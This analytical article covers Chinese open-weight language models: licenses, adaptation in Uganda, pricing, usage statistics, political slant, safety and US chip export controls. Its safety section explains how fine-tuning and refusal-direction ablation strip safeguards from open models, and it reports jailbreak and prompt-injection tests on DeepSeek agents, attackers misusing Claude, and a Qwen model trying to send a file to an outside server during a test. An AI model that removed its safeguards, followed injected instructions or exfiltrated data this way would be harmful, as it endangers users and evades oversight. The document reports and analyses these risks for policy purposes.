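Next the lab chooses a license. Many Chinese labs use Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licenses that let anyone use, change and sell the work without paying the lab, as long as they keep the copyright notice. Some labs add conditions. The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K2 in 2025 under a license that required products with very large audiences or revenues to display the model's name.

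After that, people who may never contact the lab can use the weights. Hosting companies load them onto their own servers and charge customers by the token. Other developers train the model further for a particular language or trade, then publish the result or sell it inside a product. By July 2026, developers had made more than 170,000 derivatives of a single Chinese model, according to Xinhua.

Some of the companies that host open Chinese models are American. Microsoft has offered DeepSeek's R1 to customers through its Azure AI Foundry. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that Amazon added GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, to its Bedrock service in October 2026. A German insurer that uses GLM on Bedrock, for example, sends its text and payments to Amazon. A permissive license does not require the host to pay the developer,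 though the two may agree on a payment. Microsoft and Amazon made these offers to businesses, while the US government has ordered its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products.

American developers also use Chinese models to help train their own. Global Times cites a December 2025 Bloomberg report that Meta, which also publishes open models, used Qwen and other models while training a system code-named Avocado.

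### Sunflower in Uganda

Xinhua's main example at Wuzhen was Sunflower, a language model from the Ugandan group Sunbird AI. Uganda has about 40 languages, and the big American and Chinese models handle most of them badly because little text in those languages exists online. The paper *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers started from two Qwen 3 models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, and trained them on these languages.

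Most of the work was collecting text. The team scanned out-of-print books, school textbooks and dictionaries, and gathered proverbs and folklore from community archives. A Kampala radio station, Simba FM, supplied over 500 hours of talk shows, which the team transcribed with an adapted version of OpenAI's speech recognition software. After cleaning the text, the team had about 750 million characters, a tiny amount by the standards of a large lab.

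They then continued Qwen's original training on this text. This took about eight hours for the larger model on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which would have cost a few hundred dollars to rent from a cloud company at 2025 prices. In a second stage, they trained the model on instructions paired with good answers. It still made up facts and sometimes got stuck repeating a phrase, so in a third stage they showed it pairs of answers, one good and one bad, and trained it to prefer the good one.

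To test the result, professional translators translated 100 sentences into each of 31 languages. Akera and colleagues scored the models with chrF, which measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the character sequences in a machine translation overlap with those in a human one. The unmodified 32-billion-parameter Qwen averaged 0.19, and Sunflower averaged 0.40. For translation into English, Sunflower scored 0.435, ahead of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.408 and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 0.354. Sunflower came first overall in 24 of the 31 languages. The Google and OpenAI models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may have caught up.

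Sunflower did much worse on general knowledge. On a multiple-choice test in Luganda, Kinyarwanda and Swahili, it scored 42 percent and GPT-4o scored 65 percent. The original Qwen model, which is medium-sized, scored 28 percent, barely better than guessing among four options, so local training helped a great deal but did not bring it level with a leading model.

Ernest Mwebaze, the former Google scientist behind the project, chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better, cost less and was easier to customize, Xinhua reported. His team's tests of the unmodified models give some support to the claim about languages. Qwen did better than a Google model of similar size on three of the four translation measures and worse on the fourth, chrF, but both models scored too low to be useful. Qwen may have learned the languages faster once training began, which those tests do not measure.

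"Farming assistant" describes one use of Sunflower. Language models don't contain current weather forecasts, so a farming service has to supply one for the model to put into the farmer's language. Sunbird AI's *Artificial Intelligence With Social Impact* describes one such service, which the group built with Amara Hub, a local nonprofit, for farmers in northern Uganda. Advisers are scarce there and many farmers cannot read well, so farmers speak to the system and it answers aloud. Neither Xinhua nor the independent reporters who have covered Sunflower say how many farmers use it or whether harvests have improved.

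Sunbird AI has since moved to newer base models. Its *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B* covers 67 African languages, and a compressed version is about 7.9 gigabytes, small enough to run on a good gaming computer.

### What the recipient gets and lacks

Sunbird got a model it could change freely and keep permanently. For organizations with confidential records, privacy is the greater attraction. In *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (allAfrica, 2026), Clea Broadhurst of the French broadcaster RFI found that privacy was a serious consideration for African banks and financial start-ups.

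Running a model locally does not guarantee privacy if the model can use the internet. In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in a closed environment (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A careful user would also block the model's outside connections.

The download does not include the trillions of tokens that Alibaba trained Qwen on, or the means to train a successor. Sunbird can keep improving Sunflower, but it has to wait for another company to release a much better base model. The missing training data also makes it hard to check what is in a model. An auditor can ask it thousands of questions but cannot look up which training documents led to an answer.

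Many recipients also lack chips. *Research on the Evolutionary Dynamics of the Global AI Divide* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a think-tank report supported by the WIC, puts Africa's share of world data-center capacity at less than 1 percent. According to the report, many developing countries therefore rely on foreign clouds, where their health, financial and government data come under other countries' laws. An open model lets users in these countries choose among cloud providers, which is useful, but it doesn't give them the privacy of their own server.

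### Two sums: the price of tokens and the size of the weights

In autumn 2026, DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens, the units of text a model generates, for its V4 Pro model, while the US company Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Global Times. At those prices, a firm that wanted summaries of about 1,000 tokens for each of a million documents would need about a billion output tokens, which would cost about $3,960 from DeepSeek and $20,000 from Anthropic.

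The real difference could be larger or smaller, because both companies also charge for the text a model reads, and some models use many more tokens than others to finish the same job. A cheap model that makes more mistakes also costs more to check. The saving is probably real for a simple summary, but the final bill for a difficult legal or engineering question is much harder to predict from the price of a token.

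Both prices are for using a model on its developer's servers, so DeepSeek's customer saves money but doesn't get the privacy or control described above. A model can also have a low price without open weights. Alibaba does not release the weights of Qwen4-Max but charges $4.50 per million output tokens for it, so the same billion tokens would cost $4,500. Open weights do help keep prices down, because any host can offer the same model for less.

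In Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026), Kenyan entrepreneur Sentai Simons gave a much larger estimate of the saving. He spent about $25,000 adapting a Chinese model to roughly a million legal files for a searchable archive, JibuDocs, and estimated that a service such as Claude would have cost over $1 million. At the Opus 5.5 output price, $1 million buys 50 billion tokens, or 50,000 per file, about the length of a short novel. His estimate therefore requires very long files, many passes through each, or a good deal of later use. The saving is plausible, but a factor of 40 is far above the roughly fivefold difference in list prices.

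Running the largest models also requires expensive hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits (half a byte) each, needs 500 GB of memory for its weights alone. An H200 chip has 141 GB, so four of them would barely hold the model, with little room for the text it is working on. A server with eight such chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The largest open models are bigger than that. Tunguz, a venture capitalist who writes about the industry, puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, which at 4 bits take up 1,400 GB, or the memory of ten H200s. Models of this size usually have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the parameters for each token. This saves computing time and electricity, but the server still has to keep all the weights in memory.

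African developers interviewed by the New York Times compared using a Chinese open model to owning a house and using an American closed one to renting, according to Chinese state radio's summary of the article. The comparison works well for a model the size of Sunflower. Kimi K3 is also free, but the hardware needed to run it is very expensive, so most users will rent access from a host.

### Downloads, tokens and users

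Liu Dayiheng of Alibaba's Qwen team said at Wuzhen that the company had released more than 460 open models since 2023 and that people had downloaded them over 4 billion times, 陈 reported. In July, Xinhua put total downloads of Chinese open models at more than 10 billion.

Hugging Face's own data also put Qwen far ahead. Fortune's *The US government wants allies to pick a side* (2026) cites a report in which Qwen had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. These figures are hard to reconcile with Liu's total. At half a billion downloads a month, Qwen would have added more than a billion between the August article and the summit, on top of those 3 billion and all earlier downloads. The two counts may have been made using different methods, or Liu's may have been out of date.

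Download counts measure file transfers, not people. A company that starts a hundred servers may download the same model a hundred times, and automatic software tests may download it every night. Someone choosing among five sizes of Qwen may download all five and keep one. Download counts can also understate use, because one download can serve millions of people through an app. Sunbird AI's page on Hugging Face showed 869 downloads for the 14-billion-parameter Sunflower and 36 for the larger one, but farmers who use a voice service built on such a model never download anything.

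Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, more than American models, according to the company's spring 2026 report. 龙 covers the report in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. Download shares at least compare models by the same method.

Usage data are a more direct measure of what people do with the models. OpenRouter, a US service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, publishes the number of tokens each model handles. In the week to 22 November 2026, the total was 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. Six Chinese models in the top nine accounted for 111 trillion and three American ones for 19 trillion. Chinese models therefore handled at least 53 percent of the total, and some of the remaining 80 trillion tokens may have gone to Chinese models outside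 the top nine. A year earlier, only one Chinese model was in the top nine.

However, OpenRouter's customers are an unusual group of developers who shop around, often on price. The count leaves out everyone who uses ChatGPT, buys directly from Anthropic or runs a model on their own machines. It also counts a token of routine data entry the same as a token of difficult programming. Yicai Global adds that foreign models remain strong in the work customers pay most for, so Chinese companies earn little from their lead in traffic.

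Broadhurst found the same division of labor in Nigeria, where the insurance platform Curacel uses Zhipu's GLM to write code, sort documents and answer some customer requests, but uses Western models for complex or sensitive work. Chinese models have become a normal choice for developers in many countries, and may well be the leading choice for cheap, high-volume work. The figures are not enough to estimate how many people use these models.

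### Why the labs give their weights away

Liu said at Wuzhen that researchers around the world experiment with Qwen and that what they learn helps improve the next version. This is one reason for a company to let competitors sell a model it spent heavily to develop. Another is the income from renting computing power to the model's users.

Releasing model weights for free also helps latecomers win users. Few European or African firms would have signed a contract with an unfamiliar Chinese lab in 2023, but an engineer could try its model in an afternoon. Once a team has built its tools and tests around Qwen, the next version of Qwen is the easiest upgrade. If enough teams build around Qwen, its developer's formats and conventions become informal standards.

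The Chinese government has diplomatic reasons to encourage the practice. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that strong models strengthen China's bid to help set the rules for AI. Broadhurst reports that China supports the spread of its models in Africa with training, technical help and sometimes free computing time. A government can present Sunflower as a gift to farmers, though the American Hewlett Foundation and a Canadian development agency funded the project.

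A shortage of advanced chips may matter too. A lab without enough chips to serve users worldwide can let foreign hosts run its models on their own chips. This probably explains part of smaller labs' behavior. It explains less about Alibaba, which has a large cloud business and chose to serve its newest flagship model only through that cloud.

I think the commercial motives matter most, because they explain both the releases and the exceptions. A company that gives away models to win customers will stop when it expects to earn more by charging. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, argues in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) that their long-term future depends more on economics than on ability, since only real revenue brings further investment.

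### Dependence and filtered answers

Some officials who might welcome cheap models hesitate to use Chinese ones. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that many governments are wary of building on Chinese models that lean toward Beijing on sensitive topics and whose developers have not disclosed the training data. China's embassy in Washington replied that Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines or imposing technological barriers", which responds to general suspicion of China but not to the concern about the models' answers.

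Dependence is the easier worry to answer, since nobody can take back a downloaded model and users can switch suppliers. Sunbird still has its books, recordings and test sentences, and it has already built a version of Sunflower on Google's open Gemma 4 (Sunbird AI, *Sunflower Gemma4 E2B*). Users still depend on chipmakers and data center operators, and on somebody continuing to publish good base models.

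Political filtering is a more serious problem because it can be built into a model's weights. China requires public AI services to respect "core socialist values", and developers meet the requirement in two ways. They can run a separate filter that blocks or deletes certain answers, which isn't included when someone downloads the model. They can also train the model to avoid a subject or repeat the official position, which changes the weights that people download.

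Sunflower shows the effect even though its link to Beijing is indirect. China Media Project asked it questions in Luganda about China, relations between China and Uganda, and Ugandan politics, repeating each question three times. Two of its answers about whether Chinese businesses hurt local ones stressed jobs, experience and knowledge, and only the third mentioned that competition had forced Ugandan entrepreneurs to work harder. The test was small, but Broadhurst also reports that Sunflower gave favorable answers about China's political system and avoided sensitive questions. She writes that its developers therefore chose a Google model for another project.

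In the same test, Sunflower's answers also played down domestic corruption, including the very high pay of Uganda's members of parliament, which Alibaba's Qwen models discuss freely. So this slant cannot simply have come from China. It may have entered with the local texts, or with the later training on what a good answer looks like. Anyone who adapts a model can add their own bias, and users will find it hard to tell who introduced it.

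Developers can correct an open model by training it further. In February 2025 the US company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek R1 that it had trained to answer questions the original avoided. But a developer has to know which subjects to test in every language it serves, and pay for the extra training. A farming service may reasonably decide that Taiwan does not matter to its users, but a ministry that wants help with semiconductor policy, or a school that teaches history, should not make that assumption.

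### Qwen4-Max and the distance to the best closed models

Developers can also change the terms for their next model. The Apache 2.0 license is irrevocable, so people who comply with it keep their rights to the Qwen models Alibaba has already released under it. But Alibaba can put a stricter license on its next model or not release it.

On 16 November 2026, less than two weeks after the summit, Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, only through its own apps and paid services. Stan contrasts this with earlier Qwen flagships, but according to a summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), only one earlier Max model had been open. That was Qwen3.8-Max, which Alibaba released in August. Qwen4-Max is therefore better seen as a return to the company's older practice than as the end of its openness. Alibaba has promised to publish the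 weights of smaller Qwen4 models, which are the ones that groups like Sunbird can afford to run.

Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed even though it was not the best model in the world. It came first in four of the 16 benchmarks that the company published. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, it scored 48.5, against 59.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 67.2 for Kimi K3.1, from Alibaba's Chinese rival Moonshot.

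The gap between open models and the best closed ones depends on the test. Epoch AI, a US research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. That equals 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, a study of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions.

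The secret tests are probably the better guide to how models handle unfamiliar work, because developers cannot train a model on questions they have never seen. The best open model is probably four to ten months behind the best closed one. Stanford University's AI Index reports that the top American model was 2.7 percent ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026. That gap looks smaller, but it compares countries, not open and closed models, and the ratings come from users' votes on which answer they prefer.

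A lag this long hardly matters for Sunbird or a Nigerian insurer, since translation and document sorting do not need the newest model. It matters more in programming and research, where the newest models can do jobs that last spring's could not. Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because they make existing tasks very cheap, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible.

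## The safety problem of models that anyone can download

If Alibaba learns that Qwen4-Max is helping people write malware, it can change the model the same day, because every copy runs on servers that Alibaba controls. With an open Qwen model, it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch. Downloaded copies keep working whatever the supplier later decides, which protects Sunbird AI but also lets criminals keep using the old version.

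At Wuzhen, Liu Dayiheng of the Qwen team acknowledged two safety problems that open models have and closed ones lack, according to China Youth Daily's *在乌镇，对话开源AI的未来* (2026). Nobody can recall the weights once they have spread, and no outside barrier protects the model, so whoever holds the weights can look for ways around its built-in safeguards.

### How people remove the safeguards

A company that serves a closed model can suspend accounts, screen questions and answers with a separate program, and have staff look for suspicious patterns. It also trains the model to refuse certain requests. Of these safeguards, only the trained refusals come with the weights, just as the only political filtering that comes with them is what the model learned in training.

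More training can undo these refusals. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish showed this in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). Using one graphics chip and less than $200, they briefly trained Meta's largest open chat model of the time on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The altered model refused only about 1 percent of the harmful requests in two test sets.

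In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Andy Arditi and colleagues described a way to remove a model's refusals without further training. A model turns the text of a request into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged the vectors for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction, r, that marks a request as one to refuse. If r has length 1, replacing each weight matrix W that writes to these vectors with W − rrᵀW prevents the model from writing anything along r. This worked on 13 open chat models, including several Qwen models, and had little effect on their other abilities.

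Both methods require access to a model's internals, which a closed service does not give its customers. People still get closed models to break their rules with cleverly worded prompts, but the provider can study those prompts and block them.

The provider can also see what its customers are doing. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organizations. Anthropic noticed the activity in its records, closed the accounts and warned the targets. A few of the intrusions succeeded before the company acted, so closed models are dangerous too. But if the hackers had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would have had no record of the activity and could not have cut off their access.

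### What the panel said about safety

The summit's first AI Wuzhen Dialogue, on open artificial intelligence, took up these problems on 3 November. Wang Jian of Zhejiang Lab moderated the discussion. Three of the four panelists worked for Chinese developers of open models: Liu, Gao Xi of DeepSeek and Feng Wen of MiniMax. The fourth was John Higgins, who chairs an international association for AI governance.

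Gao said that all models carry safety risks, whether people download them or use them through a company's servers, and that the malice can come from a person or from the AI. He accepted that open release may make the problems larger. *从“系好安全带”到“以人为本”，2026年乌镇峰会聚焦AI安全* (赵, 2026) quotes him as saying that colleagues were working on this through "model analysis" (模型分析) and by limiting some of the open models' abilities. Guangming Online's *人工智能乌镇对话* (2026) reports that the research was still under way. Gao did not say which abilities DeepSeek limits or how.

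In the roundup of the summit's results, 陈 reports that Gao described a system for *grading* models (模型分级) instead. This is probably a mistake, since the two Chinese terms, *fenxi* and *fenji*, sound alike and the other detailed reports use "analysis". A grading system would sort models by risk and could lead a company to withhold the most dangerous ones, while analysis wouldn't commit DeepSeek to doing either.

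Liu argued against grading access by how strong a model is. Under the scheme he described, anyone could use weak models, users of middling ones would have to meet conditions, and access to the strongest would be restricted. He objected that developers may underestimate what a model can do. Years later, better training methods could bring out abilities that nobody found at release.

He is right about the uncertainty, but it also counts against releasing the model. If a company underestimates a closed model, it can restrict access when it finds out. It cannot do that with an open one, so doubts about a model's hidden abilities are a reason to set the limit lower. Liu preferred to focus on laws, industry norms and infrastructure rather than the model itself, but those will influence a bank or a hospital much more than a criminal gang.

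### What openness gives researchers and defenders

Liu also made the main safety argument for open models. He said outsiders can inspect how they work, so more researchers can look for faults. He added that models are getting better at both attacking and defending computer systems, and that organizations could use open ones to strengthen their defenses. The roundup by 陈 credits this argument to Feng, but China Youth Daily and Zhejiang Daily's *三问AI开放共生* (2026) both attribute it to Liu.

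The work by Arditi and colleagues supports the first half of his argument. They could find the refusal direction only because they had the weights. Their result showed every developer that this kind of safety training is fragile, but it also showed everyone how to remove it.

The advantage for defenders is clearest for organizations that cannot send their code to an outside company. A power company, for example, could run an open model on an isolated machine to search its control software for flaws. But it would then have to write a repair, test it and install it at every site without cutting off the electricity, while an attacker with the same model needs only one unrepaired site. Open models therefore help defenders most where repairs are quick, and a small hospital with old equipment and no security staff gains little.

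Feng argued instead that companies and countries that adapt a model to their own data prefer an open one because they can inspect it and keep control of the result. Their engineers, suppliers and customers, she said, then work out together how to use it safely in their industry. Her argument is a good answer to the fear of depending on a foreign supplier, but it does not address the risk from people who download a model to do harm.

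Higgins said a friend who chairs a bank was anxious about using open AI because it was hard to tell where a model came from. Zhejiang Online adds that he compared open models with air travel and car repair, where long experience has settled who is responsible when something goes wrong. An open model may have many contributors and no obvious party to blame. In Xinhua's *从这场乌镇对话，读懂构建AI开源生态关键词* (2026), Higgins says he does not think open models are less safe, but that hospitals, railways and carmakers need evidence before they can trust them. He proposed shared tests and certification across borders, and admitted that developers might find the tests slow and frustrating.

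A certificate could show the bank that a particular set of weights had passed certain tests. It would no longer apply once somebody retrained the model, so the bank would have to check that its copy was the certified one, and test it again after making any changes of its own.

### The conference's report on frontier AI

The WIC also published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026: Risk Perception and Collaborative Governance* (前沿人工智能安全与治理2026：风险认知与协同治理) during the summit. "Frontier" means the most capable models. 新华网's closing report gives only the document's title, and the coverage of the dialogue does not mention it, so its risk categories, evidence and recommendations had little part in the public discussion at Wuzhen.

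The WIC's AI committee held a seminar on almost the same subject in Beijing on 15 July. An AI-generated summary on the financial site 金融界 lists the risks discussed there as misuse of models, cyberattacks, false information and the spread of dangers across borders. The first of the seminar's three recommendations was to improve the identification and monitoring of risks as frontier models advance. The seminar may indicate what the November report covers, but an AI-generated summary is weak evidence even of what was discussed at the seminar.

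In the committee's 2025 report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues sort risks into those from fast-changing technology, those from abuse and malicious use, and major global risks. Their main recommendation is a global safety system centered on the United Nations.

Their evidence is too broad to show whether downloadable models make attacks more common. They report that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. Those counts come from an OECD database that collects incidents from news articles, so part of the increase reflects how much more journalists now write about AI. They also cite 11,079 cyber incidents that the EU's security agency recorded in the year to June 2024, but that figure includes incidents whether or not anyone used AI.

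### What Moonshot's filter achieved

Moonshot has tried the approach Gao described, limiting an ability before release. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on 23 October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

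So without the filter, the new model would have scored 57.5 points higher than the old one. The filter reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. This is a real reduction, since the model now fails twice as many of the tasks (19 percent instead of 9.5), but the new Kimi is still a far better hacking tool than the previous one.

This is probably because hacking relies on ordinary programming skills. To break into a system, a model has to read unfamiliar code, find flaws in it, and write and debug a small program. A developer cannot remove those skills from a model sold as a coding assistant.

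Filtering may work better when the danger lies in specialized facts. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on text without material related to biological threats. The filtering hardly affected the models' general abilities, and they withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the removed material, far more than earlier safeguards had survived. But they could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and an AI agent with a search engine can often find such information itself.

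Moonshot's filter should likewise be harder to undo than a learned refusal, because the model has no hidden knowledge to unlock. An attacker would have to teach the model what it missed, but accounts of past attacks and working examples of malicious code are easy to find online. The 81 percent score is for the model as Moonshot made it. Testing the model again after a skilled team had spent a few weeks retraining it would give a better measure of the risk of publishing the weights.

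The filter also hurts defenders, because a security team testing its own network needs the same skills as an intruder. Gao's idea of limiting abilities therefore conflicts with Liu's hope that open models will strengthen defense, at least in cybersecurity. Zeng Yi, who chairs the WIC's AI committee, denied that there has to be such a trade-off, telling Guangming Online in *曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (2026) that research had shown a model can be very safe without any real loss of problem-solving ability. That may well be true of training a model to refuse harmful requests, but removing an ability also takes it away from honest users who want it.

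### Attacks with open models

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks by people using AI agents. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026), the attackers combined automated tools with either cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The center said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used no new methods, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

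This is better evidence of harm than a test score because it concerns real attacks. It supports Liu's admission that developers cannot control what people do with open models. The resold accounts support Gao's reply that closed models have safety problems too, though a company that discovers a resold account can shut it down.

The report does not show that open models caused the increase, or how much smaller it would have been without them. Any open models the attackers used were not necessarily Chinese. The attacks had been increasing since September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro cannot have started the rise. Moonshot published that model's weights only on 4 November, as the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Attackers were evidently managing with weaker models, which a filter on the newest one would not affect.

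### A government test of DeepSeek's safeguards

In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, so it tested the same models that anyone can download.

The center used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. With it, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The center also hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read during a task, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents built on the American models.

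The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the center belongs to a government that wants American models to win customers from Chinese ones, and DeepSeek has since replaced all three models. Openness alone probably does not explain the gap, because the American models in the evaluation included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also open-weight. DeepSeek could have trained its models to resist these tricks better.

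Better refusals would stop some careless or unskilled people, though not an expert who knows how to remove them. They would also protect honest users. For example, a firm whose agent reads customers' email needs a model that does not follow instructions a stranger has hidden in a message, and its staff have no reason to remove the safeguard.

### Whether Wuzhen set a rule for withholding weights

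The reported proposals in the Action Initiative include no rule for when a developer should keep a model's weights private. The document has a security heading, but CCTV's summary mentions no threshold, required test or deciding body. The speakers offered general principles. Wang said that openness depends on technology that people can trust, control and govern. Nii Quaynor, a Ghanaian internet pioneer, came closer to a rule. He told the main forum that openness does not require publishing everything, and that limits for privacy, security or lawful secrecy must be justified, proportionate and transparent.

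Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology told Gong and colleagues that China regulates AI by category and risk level and manages the risks throughout a system's life. This can work for an online service, but the developer of an open model loses control of it once it is released, so the important checks have to happen before release.

OpenAI ran a check of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with models already available. They found that it added little to what existing open models could do, and the company published the weights. A rule could require every leading developer to run this test and have someone outside the company review the results.

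The choice of comparison would be contentious. If each new model is allowed to be slightly more dangerous than the last open one, the small increases can add up to a large one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was a large increase by itself, scoring 48 points above its predecessor on hacking even after filtering. A rule of this kind would at least have required Moonshot to explain why that was acceptable.

Withholding weights would mostly delay public access to new abilities. The best open models are perhaps four to ten months behind the best closed ones, so an ability that a closed lab demonstrates may be available to everyone within a year. Defenders can use the delay to repair their systems, but only if competing labs also withhold their weights, and a single company has little reason to do so while its rivals publish.

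Zeng's idea that countries should warn one another would help even without an agreement to wait. Once a dangerous model is on thousands of computers, one of the few remedies left is to warn the people it could be used against. Zeng also wanted governments to alert companies to safety hazards promptly.

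## Barriers to chips and computing power

Chips are easier to control than downloaded models because someone has to make and ship each one. The United States claims authority over nearly all the best AI chips, and since October 2022 has used that authority to limit the computing power Chinese companies can get.

The US Commerce Department changed its rules twice in 2026. In January it eased limits on selling one class of chip to China, and in November it made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips located in other countries.

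### Which chips and buyers need a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, lists chips mainly by their speed. It measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Exporting a data-center chip to China requires a license if its TPP is 4,800 or more, and some slower chips also need one if their performance is high relative to their area. The list also includes servers that contain such chips and the fast memory placed beside them.

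The seller applies for the license. Chips made in Taiwan, where most of Nvidia's come from, also need one because the United States claims control over foreign products that depend on American technology.

Whether a sale needs a license depends on the buyer's nationality as well as the destination. The regulations put China in "Country Group D:5", the countries under a US arms embargo, and treat Macau the same way. Since November 2023, a company headquartered in any of these places has needed a license wherever it operates. Some exporters began to doubt this after the Trump administration stopped enforcing a broader Biden-era rule. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), a note on a trade-law blog, reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed the requirement in guidance on 31 May 2026. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore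 needs a license for chips it buys there.

Officials decide each application under a review policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the seller gives them a reason to approve, while case-by-case review has no default answer.

### The January policy on the H200

Until January 2026, the presumption of denial applied to all the leading chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some of them to case-by-case review for customers in China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth (how fast it can read its memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 meets both limits easily, and AMD's MI325X only just meets them. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed the TPP limit, with the B200 at about 36,000.

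The seller also has to meet a series of conditions:

- The chip was already on sale in the United States when the policy came out.
- American customers will not have to wait longer for their orders, and factories will not divert capacity from them.
- Total shipments to China and Macau will be no more than half of what the seller has shipped to US customers. A company that has sold 400,000 of a chip at home can send at most 200,000.
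- An independent American laboratory will test samples from each shipment in the United States.
- The Chinese buyer will screen its own customers, and the seller will list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow these sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee. The testing requirement helps the government collect the fee because chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States before they go on to China. The administration imposed a 25 percent tariff on them at entry.

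The Bureau expected only about 100 more applications a year, though a single application can cover many thousands of chips.

### How Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

Suppose a Malaysian company bought 5,000 Nvidia chips for a data center near Singapore and rented them to a lab in Beijing. The lab's engineers would send their data and code over the network, train a model and download the weights, all without owning the chips or bringing them into China.

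This was legal because of an opinion the Bureau gave in January 2009, when cloud computing was a small business. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau did not consider providing computing capacity to be an export and confirmed this view in 2014. The rules therefore let a company rent out remote access to hardware it could not have exported.

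The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts remote access by controlling the hardware in the data center. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center if it knows the center will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another listed country. If the center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs the license. Officials review applications case by case.

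"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 750 H200s or 330 B200s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a large cluster among several buildings.

A lab can still do serious work below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, published in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, which calculate about as fast as H200s. The same run would take about five months on 750 chips, compared with less than two on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. But V3 is now two years old, and a 2026 flagship model would take far longer on 750 chips.

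The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks which products or videos an app shows each user. A Chinese shopping app can therefore keep using a large cluster in Singapore to recommend products. But the same chips can train a language model at night, so the cluster's operator has to know what its customer is running as well as who the customer is.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one risk "future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about whether earlier rentals were legal "contestable". Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to worry about those claims and can comment on the rule until 19 January.

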